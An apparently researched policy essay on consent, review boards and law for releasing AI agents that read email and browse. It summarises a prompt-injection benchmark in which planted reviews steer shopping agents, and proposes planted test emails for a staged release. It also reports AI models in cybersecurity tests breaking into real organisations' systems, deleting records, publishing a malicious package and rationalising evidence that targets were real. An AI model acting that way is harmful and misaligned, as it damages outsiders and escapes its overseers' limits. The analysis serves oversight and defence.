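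According to another Anthropic analysis from 2026, new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some were supervising it as it worked instead of approving each action, and had not simply stopped paying attention.

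People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, but fewer than a quarter of those about malware or phishing. In Li and colleagues' study, interruptions helped most where the result was easy to check. When an alert interrupted a web search, participants noticed something wrong half the time, compared with about a tenth with the opening disclaimer. In the email task, the rate rose only from 9% to 15%. An agent is therefore more likely to get a real decision if it asks rarely, about something with serious consequences that the user can check quickly, than if it asks at every step.

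Many users decide in advance whether to allow a whole class of actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists choices from "Deny" to "Always allow", which is available for some personal accounts. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that, with automatic approval, a separate check compares each consequential action with the user's request and blocks those that do not match. Agreeing in advance can be valid, as when someone sets up a standing order at a bank. But the bank's customer knows the payee and the amount, whereas the agent's user also accepts whatever an attacker gets past the check, without knowing what that will be.

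### Whether users can refuse or leave

A private subscriber can easily refuse an agent and browse by hand without penalty. An employee may have less choice, as Mollen noted. OpenAI left ChatGPT agent off by default for large organisations and let each workspace's owner decide who could use it, which protects the organisation more than its staff.

Only an administrator can turn on the experimental agent features in Windows, and doing so turns them on for everyone who uses the computer. Microsoft later added a request for consent before an agent opens a person's own documents, pictures and similar folders. Agents can still reach any folder open to all the computer's users, so one person's decision to use an agent may expose files that someone else in the household left in a shared folder.

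Users can also leave fairly easily, although closing the window isn't enough. OpenAI's cloud browser stays signed in to websites until the session expires or the user clears it, and Claude keeps permission for a site until the user revokes it. Neither step recovers data that an attacker has already copied.

Users are less free to opt out of the part of the process that most resembles research. According to its help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lets people stop it from using their sessions to train models, but authorised staff may still read those sessions to investigate abuse or a security incident. There is a good reason for this, since a company can't protect anyone from attacks it can't examine. But users who opt out of training still can't stop OpenAI from using their sessions to learn about hijackings unless they give up the agent.

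Consent can also go out of date. Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default, so a pilot user who accepted an agent that asked first now has one whose actions are approved automatically, unless they change the setting back. OpenAI scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working in August 2026 and moved the agent features into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says the company is building on what it learned from Atlas and lists additions such as downloads and support for logging in to accounts. Each addition increases what a hijacked agent can do. Researchers who changed a study in this way would have to tell their subjects and, if the risks had grown, ask for their consent again.

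### Risks that adults accept with only a rough idea of them

Someone might reply that this standard is too high for ordinary life. Few drivers know their chance of a fatal crash, and few people who buy shares could describe how they might lose everything. Medical research often falls short as well. Tam and colleagues (2015), who combined studies from three decades, found that the share of clinical trial participants who understood a given element of consent ranged from about half to three-quarters. A company could fairly say that it should not have to ensure its customers are better informed than these participants were.

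The reply succeeds when a rough idea is enough, meaning that a reasonable person who learned the details would make the same choice. That is plausible for an agent that browses without access to any accounts, or one that can spend at most $50. Willison quotes similar advice from OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, at the launch of Atlas. Stuckey recommended using the logged-out mode unless a task requires the user's accounts, and reserving the logged-in mode for well-defined tasks on "very trusted sites". A person who follows this advice does not need to understand how prompt injection works.

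The comparison with driving is much less convincing when an agent has standing access to email. A user may picture an embarrassing message to a colleague, when the worst outcome is that a criminal resets the passwords to their other accounts. Drivers' rough idea of the risk also draws on a century of public experience, and most drivers have seen an accident. Nobody outside the companies has comparable knowledge of how often agents encounter attacks in private inboxes, so even a careful reader cannot estimate the danger well.

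People can consent to a risk without knowing the odds. Volunteers in a drug's first human trial agree to risks that nobody can quantify, but the researchers tell them so. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Altman similarly admitted that the company could not anticipate everything. A user who read that and limited the agent's access gave something close to informed consent. The help page for OpenAI's current cloud browser contains no equally frank statement.

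### When a review board could waive consent

If a company cannot get good consent from its users, it might hope that a review board would waive the requirement. The Common Rule's general waiver allows this only if the board finds that five conditions hold. The table applies those conditions to releasing an agent that can read and send email, and to studying the logs afterwards, two activities that are easy to confuse.

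| Condition for a waiver | Releasing the agent | Studying its logs |
|---|---|---|
| The research involves no more than minimal risk | Not met on present evidence | Plausible, if researchers protect the logs well |
| The research is not practicable without a waiver | Not met, because the company can ask every account holder | Met for most correspondents, but not for users |
| If researchers use identifiable information, they could not practicably do without it | Depends on the study | Not met where they could remove names first |
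| The waiver does not harm subjects' rights and welfare | Doubtful, since users would lose the chance to refuse a real danger | Plausible |
| Subjects receive further information afterwards, where appropriate | Possible for users | Possible for users, difficult for correspondents |

An agent released with access to email fails the first two conditions. One that only browses without accounts might pose minimal risk, but its maker could still show every user a consent screen, so a board would have no reason to excuse the maker from asking for consent.

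The study of logs has a better chance of qualifying for a waiver of consent, particularly for messages from people the company has no practical way to contact. But the company could not use that waiver to justify the risk of hijacking.

### Correspondents and other bystanders

Even if a user fully consents to an agent reading their inbox, the people whose messages are in it have not. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude on sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, this rules out every email account. Few subscribers can be following the advice that strictly, so it does more to record that Anthropic gave a warning than to protect the people who wrote the messages.

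Users have some authority over what others send them. Anyone who writes a letter accepts that the recipient may show it to a spouse or a secretary, and that a burglar may steal it. For a dinner invitation, it is reasonable to treat the recipient's agent as one more such risk. That reasoning fails when a patient writes to a doctor or an employee reports a manager, because the recipient owes the sender confidentiality and cannot waive it on the sender's behalf. Similarly, a company that gives its staff an agent can accept the risk to its own documents, but not the risk to customers whose records it holds.

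Research rules deal with such people poorly, because a board weighs the risks to subjects and correspondents often do not count as subjects. *The Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, tried to fill this gap for research on computers and networks. It kept the three Belmont principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Because a study of, say, hijacked computers can affect many people whom the researchers never meet, the report asked researchers to identify everyone with a stake in the work, including network owners and people who are not its targets. It also asked them to weigh the possible harm to all these people, and to plan how to limit the damage and whom to tell if something goes wrong.

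The report is non-binding guidance, but it suggests a duty that agent makers could meet. When a company confirms that an attacker used an agent to copy an inbox, its logs may show whose messages the agent opened. The company could then notify those people or help the user do so. Telling people afterwards is not the same as getting their consent, but it would let them change a password or warn a bank.

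Medical researchers have a similar problem with bystanders, such as relatives who could catch an infection from a volunteer. Kimmelman (2005) argued in *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders* that the rules concentrate on subjects and neglect bystanders. In 2017, an ethics panel convened for two US government research institutes considered a proposal to deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. The volunteers could consent, but they might pass the virus to a sexual partner, and it can severely harm a fetus. The panel concluded the study was premature, partly for this reason.

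Researchers who run infection studies usually protect bystanders by restricting the volunteers, for example by keeping them in a clinic until they are no longer contagious. They do not seek consent from everyone a volunteer might meet. An agent's maker can similarly restrict the agent by limiting which messages it reads for a task and preventing it from forwarding them to a new address.

### Sellers who lose a sale

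Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, measured how attacks on shopping agents affect different people. They built StakeBench, a set of 264 attacks in a working copy of an online store, and ran each attack three times on two web agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 3,168 runs. In some attacks, the attacker changed the user's own request. In the rest, the attacker could plant text only where an ordinary reviewer or seller can, such as in a product review, and these attacks succeeded between 41.67% and 68.59% of the time, depending on the agent and model.

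Attacks aimed at sellers succeeded most often, in 60% of runs on NanoBrowser and 57% on BrowserUse, compared with about 50% on each for attacks aimed at users. An attack on a seller might cancel an order or distort a product's rating. Wang and colleagues also describe a planted review that steers the agent to a particular product. The user may get an acceptable product, while a competing seller loses the sale.

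Such attacks are hard for the user to notice. When the attacker's product was in the same category as the one the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser. When it was in a different category, the rates fell to about 30%. Attacks aimed at users disrupted the requested task in fewer than a fifth of runs, so a customer who checks only whether the shopping was done will usually see nothing wrong.

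These percentages are not estimates of how often today's commercial agents fail, because Wang and colleagues used older models and did not evaluate defences. Their finding that nearly every successful attack also harms the shopping platform is less informative than it sounds, because they labelled every attack on a user or seller as harming the platform too. The comparison between users and sellers does not depend on that labelling, and it shows that a user who accepts the risk of an agent is often accepting it for someone else.

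Platforms can refuse AI agents to some extent. OpenAI says that each website decides whether to admit its cloud browser, and some block automated visitors. Small sellers on a large marketplace cannot choose, because the marketplace decides for them.

### Owners of systems that models attacked during tests

People with no connection to the agent or its user have the least opportunity to consent. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It reported a fourth incident in September and published an assessment of why the models had behaved as they did. The incidents occurred in internal tests, not product releases. No customer was involved, and no attacker had hijacked the models.

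In each test, Anthropic had asked a model to find secret information on a target machine and told it that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left the models connected to it. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts in its products. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the similarly named fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

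Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that the safeguards on a released model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

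The incidents complicate the advice that companies should learn more in the laboratory before releasing an agent. The owners of those fifteen systems had not agreed to any of this, and the laboratory protected them only while it was cut off from the internet. Anthropic notified everyone affected, in line with *The Menlo Report*, but it found the fourth incident only in August, about seven months after it happened, because its first search had missed the relevant records.

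Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own cybersecurity testing, again without the usual safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Testers who give a model such access choose to expose outsiders to risk without being able to ask them. They could learn much of this from an isolated copy of the systems concerned. Where they could not, they would need a justification that does not rest on anyone's consent.

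## Who could review a release, and under what rules

People who write to an agent's user cannot consent to the risk, and users often accept it with only a vague idea of the danger. An independent reviewer could protect both groups, but American companies seldom need one, because the Common Rule seldom covers studies they fund themselves. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, President Clinton and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments were among those who wanted the rule to cover all research on people, on moral grounds. The prevailing reply was that this would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, particularly since most of the added studies would be low-risk and similar to surveys. That is a good reason not to send every survey to a review board, but a weak reason to exempt an agent with standing access to email, which on present evidence poses more than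 minimal risk.

### Maryland's extension of the Common Rule

In 2002 Maryland's legislature passed House Bill 917, which, according to the state's attorney general, applies the federal rules to all research in the state regardless of funding. The attorney general says the law also requires review boards to give their minutes to anyone who asks, with confidential parts removed, and lets the attorney general go to court to prevent unlawful research. A year earlier, the state's highest court had decided *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute*, a case about researchers who measured the lead in the blood of young children living in Baltimore houses. Contractors had removed only part of the lead hazard from some of the houses. The court held that researchers can owe their subjects a legal duty of care, and it criticised review boards.

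The main provision, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* (reproduced on FindLaw), requires anyone who conducts research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, even where those regulations would not otherwise apply.

In September 2014 Grimmelmann, then teaching at the University of Maryland, asked the attorney general, Doug Gansler, to apply this law to Facebook and OkCupid. CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* describes his complaint that both companies had experimented on people in Maryland without informed consent or a board's approval. Grimmelmann had also asked each company for its board's minutes. Facebook refused and OkCupid did not answer, which he took as an admission that neither had a board. Gansler promised to look into the allegations and talk to the companies. Facebook replied that neither the Common Rule nor Maryland's law applied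 to its research. Gansler left office in January 2015, and neither company appears to have faced an action under the statute.

So no court ruled on the argument. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that the companies had wanted to improve their own services, not to produce "generalizable knowledge". It added that Grimmelmann's reading would require a review board for a blogger who tries out two headlines, and for a company that asks people to choose between Coke and Pepsi. The cola example is weak, because the Common Rule exempts taste tests of wholesome food. The headline example is harder to answer. But the objection about generalizable knowledge fits OkCupid, which was checking its own formula, better than Facebook, which worked with two academics and published the results in a scientific journal.

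An agent release would face the same dispute. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* gives "research" its federal meaning, so whether Maryland's law applies still depends on a project's purpose, though not on its funding. The law would therefore cover a study of how criminals treat AI agents in general more easily than a company's work on patching its own agent.

The attorney general's power is also limited. Under the section reproduced in Justia's *Maryland Health*, the office may not sue if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is unwarranted. The office would also have to learn of the research in time to stop it. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent to its paying subscribers in less than a week, so a state lawyer who read about the launch in the news could hardly have prevented it.

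### Consent before a test, but not before a sale

The European Union's AI Act requires consent for some tests of AI on the public. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* reproduces the provision, which lets companies test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, such tests can speed up development but may affect individuals, so the companies must offer guarantees in return.

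The company writes a testing plan and submits it to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved where national law allows this. The company must also register the test in an EU database and finish within six months, which it can extend once by another six. It must protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability, have qualified staff oversee the test, and make sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authority can inspect without warning. The company must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has done so. If it can do neither, it must end the test.

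artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* has the rule on consent, which people must give freely before they take part and after receiving clear information. The paraphrase in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61* lists what the company must explain, including the test's nature, aims, possible inconvenience and expected duration. People may refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would defeat the test, but then the test may not harm the people in it.

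An email agent would have trouble meeting the reversibility condition, because a company cannot take back a confidential message that an attacker has copied. By contrast, a company can withdraw a computer's rejection of a job application and have a person read the application again. The agent could probably meet the condition only if a person approved each message before the agent sent it.

The condition does not apply to most such agents, because Article 60 covers only systems in fields listed in the Act's Annex III. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment as examples. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose for which the company offers it. An agent sold to rank job applicants is high-risk, while one sold to shop and answer email for people ordinarily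 is not, although a criminal could do more damage with the second. An employer who used a general agent to rank applicants might take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, postponing most duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission had also proposed extending Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Neither change would make a general browser agent high-risk.

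Once a high-risk system is on sale, its maker no longer needs users' consent to learn from them. As Mollen notes, the Act requires the maker to monitor the system's performance throughout its life. Treating buyers differently from test subjects is defensible where a system must pass an assessment before sale, because buyers then get a product that someone has checked against the Act's requirements, and test subjects may not. But a general browser agent needs no such assessment, so its first users have neither a test subject's right to an explanation nor the assurance that the product has been checked. Calling the product a "research preview" does not make them test subjects, because under the Act even a free product is on the market if the company supplies it commercially.

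### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, except for real-world testing. It separately exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Neither exemption covers an agent that a company is already selling.

The exemption does matter for the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. The Commission's AI Office could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August, and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests to 24 August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’*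 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a disagreement, reported by Euronews, over whether the EU's AI Act applies when an agent escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could intervene once a model had escaped and affected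 the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data. Nobody intended these models to attack strangers, so this definition does not settle the matter in the Commission's favour. A more promising argument is that the companies failed to assess their risks properly. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as such a failure even though they happened in internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) treats OpenAI's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face as reportable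 under the Act, but warns that later incidents may not be.

On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could begin that month or in January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Commission doesn't need the laboratory argument for a released agent, since the underlying model is on the market. It can evaluate the model, require the company to reduce certain risks, and restrict or recall it. These powers are mainly for "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm. An email that hijacked agents in a hundred thousand inboxes might qualify, but one emptied inbox would not. The Commission and the FTC would usually act after people had been exposed to the danger. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies on 14 October.

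### Boards, committees and outside testers

The legal scholar Ryan Calo offered a voluntary alternative in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), a year before the public learned of Facebook's experiment. Government or industry would commission a statement of principles for research on consumers, much as Congress had commissioned the Belmont Report. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would set up a small committee of employees with different training, such as lawyers and engineers. The committee would quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers and examine the others more closely.

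A company's own review committee would know the product and could work fast, but its members would depend for their pay and promotion on the company whose launch they were delaying. Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, note that Microsoft and Meta have created internal boards but doubt that these can be truly independent. They also say that Facebook's own board approved its experiment on emotions, which seems to conflict with Grimmelmann's inference that Facebook had no board. If an internal group did review the study, it allowed Facebook to go ahead without telling the users.

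Polonioli and colleagues want companies to do more than the law requires, an approach they call "soft ethics". For tests of more than minimal risk, they favour review by a board of employees and outsiders such as academics. The board might publish its reviews or release them on request. Companies would complete an "A/B Test Card" of 15 questions, including whether a test is the only way to learn the answer, how users consent, how vulnerable people are protected, and what would make the company pause or stop. People in risky tests would receive money or premium features, which would let them know they were in a test and give the company a reason to run fewer unnecessary tests.

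Because outside members might be slow, Polonioli and colleagues would let the employee members approve a test without them if the employees all agreed and the review had passed a time limit. That may be tolerable for a new recommendation algorithm, but it would let a company launch an agent that can send email while the outside members were still waiting for an answer about hijacking.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter rules for the largest developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. The proposal covers the most capable models, not what a browser extension may do with someone's inbox, but outside testers could examine both.

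Security testers and ethics boards have different expertise. A security team can establish that attackers succeed 2% of the time within 15 attempts, but it isn't especially qualified to decide whether that rate is low enough for people who gain nothing from the agent and never agreed to it. An ethics board could make that judgement, but someone else would have to measure the rate first.

| Reviewer | Independence | When it acts | Power to stop a release |
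|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Conflicted members stand aside, but many boards belong to the institution they review | Before research starts | Yes, if the law or the company's own policy requires its approval |
| Calo's board, or another internal ethics committee | Low, since the members are employees | Before a project starts | Only what the company grants |
| Polonioli and colleagues' mixed board | Moderate | Before a risky test | Yes, until the time limit passes |
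| Outside testers | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Before release, if the company or the law gives them access | None of their own |
| EU market surveillance authority under Article 60 | High | Before and during a test | Can refuse or halt the test, but only for listed high-risk systems |
| European Commission | High | Mostly after release | Can restrict or recall a general-purpose model |
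| Maryland's attorney general | High | After learning of unlawful research | Must ask a court |

None of these reviewers is at once independent of the company, involved before release and able to block a general browser agent's release. The power to block is important. The University of Zurich's ethics committee could only advise on the Reddit experiment, which went ahead in breach of the forum's rules.

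### Delay, expertise and capture

Security engineers have good reason to fear a slow board. Suppose attackers hijack 20 sessions a month and a new safeguard would prevent nine-tenths of those hijackings. If a board takes two months to approve the safeguard, attackers hijack 36 sessions that it would have protected. The Common Rule handles a similar problem by letting researchers change an approved study without waiting when they must remove an immediate hazard to subjects. A rule for agents could let companies install patches at once and require approval only for changes that increase exposure, such as permission to send email without asking. Delaying a new permission mostly just inconveniences users.

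The board should still look at patches afterwards, because a new safeguard can create a new weakness, as Anthropic's filter against misuse did.

Companies might also learn to write answers that satisfy reviewers without committing to anything. Polonioli and colleagues' card is open to this because a company answers the questions and rates its own compliance. When asked "What plans are there to monitor the test?", a company could write a paragraph that no one can hold it to. Good writing would be much less help if the company had to commit to pausing when more than eight of 3,000 test attacks succeed. Review therefore works better when companies have to commit to numbers that outsiders can check.

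Ordinary ethics boards also know little about computer security. Polonioli and colleagues cite a study in which only 6% of boards had adequate tools for considering internet research, and prompt injection is more specialised than most internet research. But a board doesn't have to find the attacks itself. The Common Rule lets it bring in experts who advise without voting, and a board for AI agents could refuse to consider a release until independent testers had reported.

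Capture is the hardest of these problems to solve, because using outside reviewers doesn't solve it if the company chooses and pays them. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had invented a medical device, a gel for surgeons to pour into a patient's abdomen, and submitted a fake study of it to three commercial review boards. Two rejected the study, but the third approved it unanimously, so a company free to choose among them could have had the study approved.

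The obvious remedy is to have a public body assign the reviewer and companies pay into a common fund. Publishing the reviewer's decisions would also help. Maryland's rule on minutes gave an outsider a way to ask Facebook whether anyone had reviewed its study, though it did not lead to a prosecution. The rule's exception for confidential material would let a board publish its reasons while keeping unfixed flaws secret.

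These remedies would make a board more independent, but they would not be evidence that its decisions prevent harm. A board is therefore easier to justify for agents with dangerous permissions than for every new feature.

### A protocol for one agent

The protocol below is for an imaginary agent that reads and sends email. A board advised by security testers reviews the release. Most of the board's members come from outside the company. A public body appoints these outside members, and the company cannot dismiss them. The numbers are illustrative, but the company and the board would have to set the actual numbers before the first user joined.

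| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Group size | 1,000 adult volunteers, then 10,000, then 100,000, for at least a month each. The board must approve each step and the general release. |
| Exclusions | Nobody whose inbox holds patients', clients' or sources' confidences, and no employee whose employer made the choice. The agent cannot open password-reset messages, and needs approval to write to a new address. |
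| Disclosure | One screen gives the purpose, the worst plausible outcomes, the measured attack success rate with the number of attempts and safeguards, and a safer alternative. It says that users often fail to notice attacks. Users answer two questions about the risk before they can continue. The agent's emails tell recipients that an AI agent reads the inbox. |
| Test attacks | Each stage includes 3,000 harmless planted emails, written by outside testers. Users know that some will come, but not which. |
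| Stopping rule | The company may not expand if more than eight planted emails succeed. If a real attacker makes the agent send a message, lose money or reveal private data, the company suspends the permission involved for everyone until the board accepts a fix. |
| Incident reporting | The company tells the board within 72 hours, and tells affected users and identifiable correspondents as soon as it can. It publishes the number of incidents after each stage, and details of a flaw once it has fixed it. |
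| Compensation | The company pays proven losses of up to $50,000 per person, including correspondents, without requiring proof of negligence. |

The planted emails are necessary because a small group would seldom meet a real attack. At the rate invented earlier, one attack in 100,000 sessions, 1,000 people running 20 sessions a month each would meet about one attack every five months. The company could expect two a month with 10,000 users and 20 a month with 100,000. The early stages therefore mainly test the agent, and the company starts to learn about criminals only in the last stage. A planted email might tell the agent to send a code word to an address that the testers control. If the agent obeyed, it would reveal the weakness without exposing anything private.

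The limit of eight is based on a target success rate below 0.5%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the testers would expect 15 successes in 3,000 attempts and would see eight or fewer only about 4% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 0.2% would meet the target but still fail the test about 15% of the time. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Sending the same email 3,000 times would be closer to one test than to 3,000, so the testers need many different attacks. The company must not see these attacks in advance.

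Compensation would cost little if the agent were as safe as in the earlier example, where the hypothetical losses were $52,000 a month for 10 million users. At that rate, a group of 100,000 users would lose about $520 a month, and a $50,000 loss would occur about once every eight years. That loss could occur in the first week, so the company would have to set the money aside before the trial began.
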